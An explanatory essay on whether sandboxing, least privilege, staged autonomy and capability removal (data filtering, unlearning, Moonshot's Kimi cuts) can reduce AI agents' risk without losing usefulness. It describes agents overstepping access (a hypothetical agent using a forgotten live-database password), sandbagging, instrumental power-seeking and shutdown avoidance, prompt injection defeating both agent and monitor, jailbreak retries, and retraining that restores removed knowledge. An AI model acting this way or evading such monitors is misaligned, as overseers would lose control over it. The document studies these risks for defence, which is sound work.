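# Whether capability and risk in autonomous AI agents can be separated by sandboxing and staged autonomy

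## What are capability, autonomy and risk in an AI agent, and what would separating them mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. It takes in information about its surroundings, plans, acts through software tools such as a web browser or a command line, and uses the results to choose its next step. The abilities that make an agent useful, such as planning over many steps and working around obstacles, also let it do damage. Developers therefore look for ways to limit the danger while keeping the usefulness. One is sandboxing, or running the agent in an isolated computing environment that limits what it can reach. Another is staged autonomy, or widening the agent's independence or access in steps, each conditional on evidence from the one before. Researchers disagree about how far such methods can work, partly because they use the same words for different things.

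### The agent loop

Suppose a company's payment service, the program that charges customers' cards, starts charging some customers twice. An engineer asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

The engineer's request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that surrounds the model. The harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in and the engineer's request. The model returns either a message, which ends the loop and gives control back to the engineer, or a request for a tool call, such as a search of the code for the function that sends charges to the card network. The harness runs the search, adds the output to the prompt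 and sends the whole prompt back. The model might then request to read a file, then to run the service's tests, then to change four lines so that a slow reply from the card network no longer triggers a second charge, then to run the tests again. One request from the engineer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bolin points out that the main product is often the code the agent has changed on the machine, which the closing message only reports.

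Nobody sets the order of these steps in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a workflow by the agent's cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. Stripe's *Minions*, which describes the coding agents the payments company runs on its own code, explains that a workflow follows a fixed graph of steps, while in an agent the model picks each tool call based on the last result.

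The model only produces text. Files change and money moves when the harness carries out a tool call, so any good or harm the agent does happens through that step. If a call fails, for example because the test database refuses a connection, the harness adds the error to the prompt like any other result, and the model proposes something different.

### Capability, propensity, access and autonomy

In the refused connection example, suppose an old configuration file contains a password for the live database, which holds real payments. Whether the agent gets into that database depends on four things, which people tend not to distinguish when they call an AI "powerful".

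Capability is what a system can do when it tries, given suitable tools. Harding and Sharadin (2024) developed this idea philosophically in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sums up the resulting definition: a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the thing if it "tried". So a model may be able to open the live database even if it declines to, and may be able to write the right commands even if it has no database tool. A low test score doesn't prove a lack of ability either, because a model may perform below its capabilities in an evaluation, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call sandbagging in the second *International AI Safety Report*. At the payment company, capability changes when the engineer swaps in a stronger model and leaves the files, tools and approval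 rules alone. The new model traces a fault that the old one could not, and is probably also quicker to recognise what the password opens.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. Two equally skilled models could respond differently to the refused connection. One might report the problem and stop, while the other might try the password because its task was to get the tests running. Bengio and colleagues define alignment itself as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Training and standing instructions in the prompt can both change propensity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *How we contain Claude across products* that because models are probabilistic, such measures shape what an agent tends to do but don't change what it could do.

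Access is the set of files, credentials, networks and tools that an agent can reach. If the engineer deletes the old configuration file, the model keeps the same skill and habits, but the agent loses that route into the live database. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a broader term, affordances, for the resources and opportunities an environment gives a system to affect the world, and argues that they partly determine how close the system comes to the limit of its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access, the channels through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, its authorisations to take particular actions. The distinction may be useful here because nobody authorised the agent to use that password, yet the agent could reach it. The possible damage depends on what the agent can reach, whatever its owner intended. Access also varies in degree, and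 Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to live systems.

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step. The engineer can set the harness to ask before every command, see the one with the password in it and refuse. Or the engineer can let the agent run overnight, and nobody sees the command until morning. The model, its tendencies and its access are the same in both cases. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) generalize this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, holding an agent's model, tools and computer fixed and varying only the user's role, from operator to observer. They also describe an agent with a great deal of autonomy and hardly any power, which can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating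 Capability from Permission*, a framework from researchers at ExxonMobil, compare a capable agent that needs approval to an employee who is fully able to do a task alone but may still have to ask first.

Capability and autonomy are easier to distinguish in definition than in measurement. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent completes tasks but show very little about how often it involves its user.

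The four quantities are different, but they can still affect one another. A stronger model may find a password that a weaker one would have missed, and so widen its own access. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, even though a developer can design the two separately. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) go much further in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, describing an "inseparable relationship" between agent capabilities and system-level risk. Part of this follows from their autonomy scale, on which each step up also adds abilities such as memory, planning or reflection on past failures. The scale therefore can't separate autonomy from capability, whether or not they can be separated in practice. The rest of the claim depends on how often greater skill gives an agent more access, which is an empirical question.

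### Risk and blast radius

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. European law defines it the same way, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models. The code also reflects the distinctions above. Developers who follow it must look for sources of risk beyond capabilities, including a model's propensities and affordances, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

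For an agent at work on a task, the definition comes to a sum over everything that could go wrong:

$$R = \sum_i p_i d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of failure $i$ and $d_i$ is the damage it would do. For the payment service, the list might begin with a broken test environment, which is fairly likely and would take up an hour of someone's time. A repair that passes its tests but makes the double charging worse would be further down, and the deletion of live payment records would be near the end. The size of $d_i$ depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where an engineer can restore the old version, with one that sends irreversible control commands to an industrial chemical process.

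Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. If $B$ stands for the blast radius, then no single $d_i$ can be larger than $B$, and so

$$R \le B \sum_i p_i$$

This bound is crude, but it is practical because it doesn't require engineers to estimate the probability of rare failures, which is very hard. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks will almost certainly not appear in a trial of a thousand. To work out the blast radius, an engineer needs only a complete list of what the agent can reach. The weakness is that the list may be incomplete, as it was when nobody had listed the forgotten password.

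The four properties affect different parts of the sum. Propensity affects the probabilities. Access affects the damage and determines the blast radius. Autonomy affects both the probabilities and the damage, because a person who approves each step may catch a bad one, and an unattended agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks. Capability lowers some probabilities and raises others, because a more skilled agent makes fewer blunders but can also cause failures that were previously impossible for it.

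In an invented example, failures become less likely but more expensive. The coding agent makes repairs, and 2 in every 100 go wrong and cost £1,000 to put right. The expected harm is 0.02 × £1,000, or £20 per repair. A better-trained model then halves the failure rate to 1 in 100, so the company lets the agent work directly on the live database, where a failure costs £10,000. The expected harm rises fivefold to 0.01 × £10,000, or £100 per repair. With the better model and unchanged access, it would have fallen to £10. With the new access, the failure rate would have had to fall to 1 in 500 to keep the expected harm at £20. Anthropic similarly describes failures in its own deployments as becoming less likely while the theoretical blast radius grows.

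Expected harm can be misleading because it is an average. A company can absorb £1,000 mistakes all year but might not survive losing its payment records, even if both contribute equally to expected harm.

### Three possible answers

The wider access may still be worthwhile despite the fivefold rise in expected harm. An agent that works on the live database may repair faults that never appear in test data, and those repairs may well be worth more to the company than the extra £80. Judging a safety method therefore requires measuring both expected harm and usefulness. For the payment company, usefulness could be measured by the number of faults repaired in a month.

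Full separation would mean that a method reduces harm without changing usefulness. With partial separation, both fall, but harm falls by a larger proportion. With no separation, both fall by the same proportion. The table continues the invented case, starting from an agent that makes 100 repairs a month with £100 of expected harm per repair.

| | Repairs a month | Expected harm a month | Harm per repair |
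|---|---|---|---|
| Before any restriction | 100 | £10,000 | £100 |
| Full separation | 100 | £1,000 | £10 |
| Partial separation | 80 | £1,000 | £12.50 |
| No separation | 50 | £5,000 | £100 |

In the bottom row, the harm has halved, but the company could have had the same result by switching the agent off every other day, so the method has not succeeded. A method can do even worse by reducing usefulness more than it reduces harm. The same method may also belong in different rows for different work. Cutting the agent off from real customers barely affects its ability to repair a fault that an engineer can reproduce with made-up ones, but it may make a fault that only shows up in real payment histories impossible to repair.

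Stripe's practice looks like at least partial separation. Its coding agents work unattended and without confirmation prompts, each on a disposable development machine, or "devbox", that has no access to real user data, live services or unrestricted network connections. Stripe reasons that any mistake stays within the "limited blast radius of one devbox". After human review, its engineers merge more than 1,300 code changes a week that agents wrote entirely. This is good evidence that a tightly confined agent can be useful, but weaker evidence that confinement prevents harm, because accidents that didn't happen are harder to count than merged changes. Most claims about separation have the same problem.

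Developers have four main methods, and each should be judged by which of the three answers it delivers and on what kind of work. Leaving abilities out means building a system that lacks a dangerous skill or doesn't act independently. Sandboxing leaves the skill in place and puts a boundary around the environment where the agent uses it. Restricting permissions means giving the agent only the tools, files and credentials its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Staging autonomy means starting the agent under close supervision or with narrow access, then loosening supervision or widening access only as the agent's record justifies it.

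## Why might the same abilities make an agent both useful and dangerous?

All four methods depend on developers being able to reduce an agent's danger without giving up much of its usefulness. A familiar argument holds that they can't fully do this, because useful and dangerous behaviour draw on the same abilities. An agent that is good at finding weak points in software can help the software's owner or a thief. Planning and persistence help with almost any goal, including goals that nobody wanted the agent to have. A separate safety program watching the agent would also have to understand the work nearly as well as the agent does, because the same act can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. The argument is mostly right about the shared abilities, but it is much less convincing about how much danger has to come with a given amount of usefulness.

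### One skill, opposite ends

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its owner never intended, such as reading other customers' records. Although defenders want to repair vulnerabilities and attackers want to exploit them, both search for them in nearly the same way. They read the code, guess where its author was careless, and test the guess. A model that learns to do this for defenders could probably do it for attackers too.

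The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can attack computer networks by having them break into simulated ones, called cyber ranges, without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

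The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for a later, much harder range, which simulates the network of a fictional research company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. All three models tested came from OpenAI.

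| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the figures measure capability and don't show what a member of the public could get the released version to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, so the test couldn't show whether the models would have escaped notice. It also notes that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the institute had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly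 inside the simulation, and that the network had no cloud services or real users. Some of these conditions made the job easier. The network's small size could have made it easier or harder, since a small network has fewer ways in but also less to search.

Even allowing generously for all this, the result is strong evidence that the skills overlap. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. An engineer would want a coding agent to do the same when investigating why a payment service charges some customers twice.

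Defenders have gained from these skills too. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in one monthly release, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with an average of around 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

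But defenders still have work to do after they find a flaw. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in important software, and Anthropic reports some of the findings to open-source projects itself. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, most of them still unconfirmed. Outside reviewers had looked at 6,376 and judged 6,009 valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

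Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 5,276 vulnerabilities in the smaller list of findings that Anthropic publishes, after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Only 217 had a fix. Anthropic had reported 4,866 to the software's maintainers with no fix on record, and had yet to report the other 193. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to its totals, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

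The figure of 217 understates the project's achievements. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, notes that the public list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. There is still a delay, which Anthropic blames on a shortage of people to check what its models find. Some of the reports are also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

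Attackers don't face this delay. They need one flaw that works, while defenders have to confirm the flaw, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. A model that finds flaws twice as fast could therefore help attackers much more than defenders, at least until repairs speed up too. So far, VulnCheck's figures show little sign of the feared wave of attacks. It attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting two of them. That is somewhat reassuring, though attackers might still exploit the others later.

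The skill is the same on both sides, but the balance of good and harm depends on things outside the model, such as how many maintainers a project has and who holds the skill. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests, but only to security professionals it has approved. The model's abilities are unchanged, and OpenAI decides access based on who is asking. This makes sense for requests that look the same whether they come from a bank's security team or from someone trying to rob the bank. A developer could also try to remove the hacking skill from the model, but then the bank's security team would lose it too.

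### Abilities that help with almost any goal

Planning, persistence and getting round obstacles are much harder to single out than hacking, because an agent uses them for everything. When a coding agent can't connect to its test database, its ability to try something else means an engineer doesn't have to watch it. The same ability may lead it to an old configuration file that contains the password for the live database.

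The theory behind this worry predates today's agents. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. It argued that a few instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

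An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. That is why Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" and compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return, which people do without any urge to, because not filing would interfere with much else. He also thinks that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice such reasons. If so, greater capability makes an agent better at its task and also more likely to see that a password, or more computing power, would help.

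Some instrumental goals, such as continuing to exist next week, matter very little for a coding agent with an hour's work to do. But extra files and credentials can be useful within minutes, so seeking access is probably the part of instrumental convergence to worry about most in ordinary deployments.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled the world as a finite set of states, with an agent that moves between them by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent wants as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state $s$ as

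$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in the state, $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward an agent could collect from that state by acting perfectly, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over many possible reward functions. A state therefore has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well whichever of those reward functions it had.

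Roughly, the theorem is that if one action keeps open a matching copy of every option that another action keeps open, plus some further options, then for most reward functions the action with more options is at least as likely to be the best one. The exact meaning of "most" is that if you shuffle the numbers in any reward function among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the action with more options as favour the other.

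Suppose an agent can either allow itself to be shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. The agent is patient and cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. With 99 alternatives instead of three, staying on would be best in 99% of the assignments.

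The theorem is sound, but it applies to perfectly optimal agents in a finite world they fully understand, and no language model is like that. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its argument still relies on counting possible targets, but developers don't choose targets at random. They might train for one of the 6 arrangements in which the agent accepts shutdown. We can't learn from counting arrangements how likely the developers are to succeed, or whether the trained model maximises any reward at all.

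Philosophers have also questioned how far the convergence goes. Gallow notes that Bostrom urges humility about what a superintelligent agent would want, but not about the means it would use. Gallow asks what it would be rational for an agent with random desires to do, and finds a bias towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more options later, but not towards several of the other goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks this gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

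The other main thesis of Bostrom's paper, orthogonality, supports a more practical reply. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent agent could therefore have goals that include staying within its limits, although people usually cite the thesis as a reason to worry, because such an agent could also have terrible goals. A coding agent that aimed to stay within its limits would treat the live database as out of bounds and keep trying to reproduce the fault with made-up customers. The danger from planning skill therefore depends heavily on propensity. Bostrom adds that a combination being possible doesn't make it easy to build.

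In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reply. They separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, a broader sense than Turner and colleagues use. A superb planner with no credentials, money or network connection can change very little. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore focus on limiting the power that AI systems get, and would worry less about how capable the systems become. Power in this sense is close to what access and autonomy give an agent, and engineers can set both.

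I find that mostly persuasive, with one large exception.

 

Some abilities let an agent gain more power than its owner gave it. In the Zero Energy test, the models started with no login credentials and ended with administrative control of the company's research systems. In 2026, agents under test also got into real companies' systems. Whether limiting an agent's power works therefore depends on how skilled the agent is at breaking the limits and how strong the limits are.

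### Could a separate program tell good acts from bad ones?

Suppose developers accept that an agent has dangerous abilities and put a second program between the model and its tools. This safety layer checks each tool call and either allows or blocks it. The agent would keep all its abilities while the layer prevented their dangerous uses.

Suppose the coding agent requests permission to delete a table of payments. The same command may be routine cleanup in the test database and a catastrophe in the live one. The layer can handle this case with a rule a few lines long that checks which database the agent is connected to.

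The four-line change to the charging code might stop the double charges, or it might stop them for most customers and charge the rest three times. A list of forbidden commands can't prevent the second outcome, because editing that file is the agent's job. The layer has to check whether the new code will do what the company wants, which requires much of the knowledge the agent needed to write the change.

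Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. A layer that checks an agent's programs can avoid this limit by blocking whatever it can't verify, but it will also block good work, which makes the agent less useful.

The trade-off between blocking harmful calls and allowing harmless ones gets worse when harmful calls are rare. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a week and 10 are harmful, a layer that blocks 90% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones will stop 9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the calls it blocks are harmless. To block fewer harmless calls without missing more harmful ones, the layer needs more information about each call, such as what the engineer asked for and what the agent did earlier.

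Developers seem to be moving in that direction. OpenAI says that, in preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations and gave its monitoring systems more context on high-risk users. This would help partly because a patient attacker can split a forbidden job into requests that each look innocent.

But the layer may not need to be as capable as the agent, because checking work is often easier than doing it. The agent might spend an hour finding the cause of the double charges, while a reviewer who sees the finished change and the test results could judge it in five minutes. It is uncertain how often this holds for agents' work. It probably holds well for a change that comes with good tests, and less well for one with subtle effects that appear months later.

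A second reply, which seems stronger, is that the layer doesn't need the agent's access even if it needs the agent's level of judgement. It can be a capable model with no tools, whose only output is "allow" or "block". The company then has two capable models, but only one can access the payment records. The worst the layer can do alone is block everything or let everything through.

The weakness is that the agent and the layer may fail together. If the layer is a copy of the agent's model, it may well make the same mistake about the same code. The same attack may also work on both. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A layer that reads the page for context could follow them as well. Suppose the agent makes a bad decision once in 100 tasks and the layer misses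 one bad decision in 10. If the failures are independent, a bad decision gets through once in 1,000 tasks. If the layer misses every bad decision, one gets through once in 100 tasks, the same rate as without the layer.

The argument against a separate layer is therefore strongest when harm depends on what an action means, as with the charging code. A simple rule can be enough when harm depends on where the action takes place, and persuasion has no effect on such a rule.

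### Do more capable models behave better?

More capable models make fewer plain mistakes. If they also behaved better in general, progress in capability would by itself reduce some of the danger. Richard Ren and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Safetywashing* (2024). They reduced many language models' results on standard capability tests to one overall score per model, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score.

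"Safetywashing" found that scores on some safety tests closely followed models' general capability. More capable models did better on questions about ethics and on a test of avoiding common falsehoods. But they looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge that would help someone make weapons, and they tended to do worse on a test of ethical behavior in text games. The paper's title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

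The contrast between the ethics questions and the games fits the distinction between capability and propensity, because answering a question about ethics depends largely on knowledge, whereas the games record what a model does. But the study is from 2024, and most of its benchmarks had models answer questions, so we can't conclude much from it about agents that work for hours with real tools.

OpenAI's more recent safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. The AI Security Institute ran the same two models on Zero Energy, where Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Astra was therefore much better than Sol at attacking a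 network, but less likely to help an attacker.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and credits the better refusals to new training techniques. The results are therefore evidence that a more capable model can behave better when its developer works to improve its behavior, but they don't show that greater capability alone produces the improvement.

Whether Astra is safer overall depends on how its stronger refusals combine with its greater capability. Sol complied with 41% of the requests and Astra with 8.5%, about a fifth as many. But attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would get through Sol's refusals almost every time and Astra's about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, a fivefold improvement per request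 can shrink to a much smaller one against a persistent attacker, and an attacker who succeeds now has the use of a more capable model.

Finding flaws, planning and getting round obstacles are the same abilities in good uses and bad ones. A developer who removes one of them to prevent an attack should therefore expect to lose some repairs as well, and would have to measure to find out how many. But the evidence here doesn't support a fixed ratio of harm to usefulness. A project with more maintainers gets more good out of the same flaw-finding model, and the payment company's better model could lower or raise the expected harm per repair, depending on the access it got.

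## Can dangerous abilities or independent action be left out of the system itself?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats autonomy, generality (how many kinds of task a system can handle) and intelligence (how well it handles them) as properties that developers can limit separately. A robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy but very little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very good at that one task but has no autonomy. A self-driving car that drove better than any person would have autonomy and intelligence but little generality. The Consensus considers systems with all three properties the hardest to control, so leaving out any one of them should make a system easier to control.

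Intelligence is the simplest to limit, because a company can use a weaker model for work that doesn't need a strong one, such as summarising documents. But the engineer investigating the double charges wants a strong model because weaker ones can't find the fault. For hard work, developers can instead limit generality, by removing a dangerous subject from the model, or autonomy, by building a system that doesn't act by itself.

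### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. Data filtering removes dangerous documents before this stage begins. Machine unlearning further trains a model that has already learned dangerous material until the model stops producing it.

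In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They aimed to produce models without any biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and measured their success with harmless questions on closely related science.

Their filter had two stages. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics and listed their key terms, and a simple text search then checked every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A second, much smaller model read the rest and estimated whether each was ordinary biology or the kind the researchers wanted to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.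 In the two main versions, though, the researchers used the second model only on data for the last part of training, or not at all. For most of the training data, they removed every document the keyword search flagged, because they preferred losing some harmless biology to letting dangerous text through.

Checking that a model lacks knowledge of a subject is hard because it can score above chance on a test without that knowledge. The standard test has four options per question, so blind guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

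For small models answering exam questions, filtering the training data comes close to full separation. It probably also weakens them in neighbouring subjects, since a vaccine researcher needs some of the same virology as a weapon maker. To reduce this damage, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, so the model could still learn from the rest of a page that contained a bad paragraph. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also worked better on larger models. For the largest, an unfiltered model could have learned as much medicine with roughly one 7,000th of the computing power.

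Unlearning is cheaper to try because the developer doesn't have to train a new model. One method, circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ those of the model after further training. The training then tries to make this quantity small:

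$$L = c_1 \lVert h'(x_{\text{keep}}) - h(x_{\text{keep}}) \rVert + c_2 \max\left(0, \cos\left(h'(x_{\text{drop}}), h(x_{\text{drop}})\right)\right)$$

The first term penalises any change in how the model processes harmless text. The second penalises any remaining resemblance to how it originally processed dangerous text, and reaches zero when the new activations are at a right angle to the old ones. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the two terms. This training scrambles the model's handling of the dangerous subject, but most of what the model learned may remain. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters them.

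That makes a big difference for open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then run or retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models and some circuit-broken ones in several ways.

| What the attacker does | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the question directly | Scores low | Scores low |
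| Retrains it on unrelated encyclopedia articles | Still scores low | Knowledge soon returns |
| Retrains it on the missing biology | Improves, but stays well below an unfiltered model | Knowledge returns far sooner |
| Supplies the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Still scores low |
| Retrains it and supplies the answer | Answers well | Answers well |

The third attack ran for 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. This is a real improvement, though the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors. Training text may be harder to get than computing time. The biology documents and test questions made for this kind of research cost over $200,000, and text on actual weapons would probably be even harder to collect.

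The fourth row is more worrying for agents. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they could still read and reason about a subject left out of their training. An agent with a web browser can put the missing pages into its own prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, therefore warns that removing a capability in training gives only a limited guarantee once a model has online search.

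*Deep Ignorance* played down this problem in a 2025 footnote, arguing that anyone with a search tool could look things up without the model. O'Brien (2026) now considers that a mistake from the chatbot era. O'Brien can already program but still gets enormous help from a fleet of Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. Agents might similarly help someone who can already find dangerous papers to use them. O'Brien concludes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and worries that the original paper made filtering look better than it is.

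A company that keeps its weights private can make use of the same weakness. It can give everyone the same underlying model, keep the dangerous material in a separate database, and connect the model to that database only for users it trusts, such as a vaccine researcher who needs the virology.

### Cutting a skill: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking. Its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. According to Moonshot's explanation, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), some of the ability came from security material mixed into general training data, and some from security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Moonshot removed the security material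 from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model got three attempts at each task and succeeded if it could make the program run code of its choosing. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

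Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, and the released model was still more than twice as successful as the old one. That reduction would make little difference to an attacker with a list of targets.

The experiment probably understates what filtering could do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably retained what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Filtering security material from the start of training might produce a much larger drop, but testing this would require paying to train a new model.

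It is also hard to tell how much the cuts reduced the model's usefulness. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it is clearly still good at programming. But to measure the loss, we would need the uncut version's score on the same test.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), and it seems to have succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with the one Anthropic had released in June. The two were about level on three new simulated networks, and neither finished the hardest. But K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, and Moonshot can't recall it or watch what people do with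 it. The policy keeps the most dangerous skills out of public hands for some months. In July the institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, and it thinks the gap has broadly held.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

The password in the forgotten configuration file is a fact stored in one place, so the agent can't work it out once the engineer deletes the file. The ability to notice that a programmer forgot to check the length of an input is harder to remove, because a model can learn it from millions of ordinary programs, bug reports and repairs. The agent needs the same ability to fix the double charges, and deleting all the training material that teaches it would also remove most of the model's programming ability.

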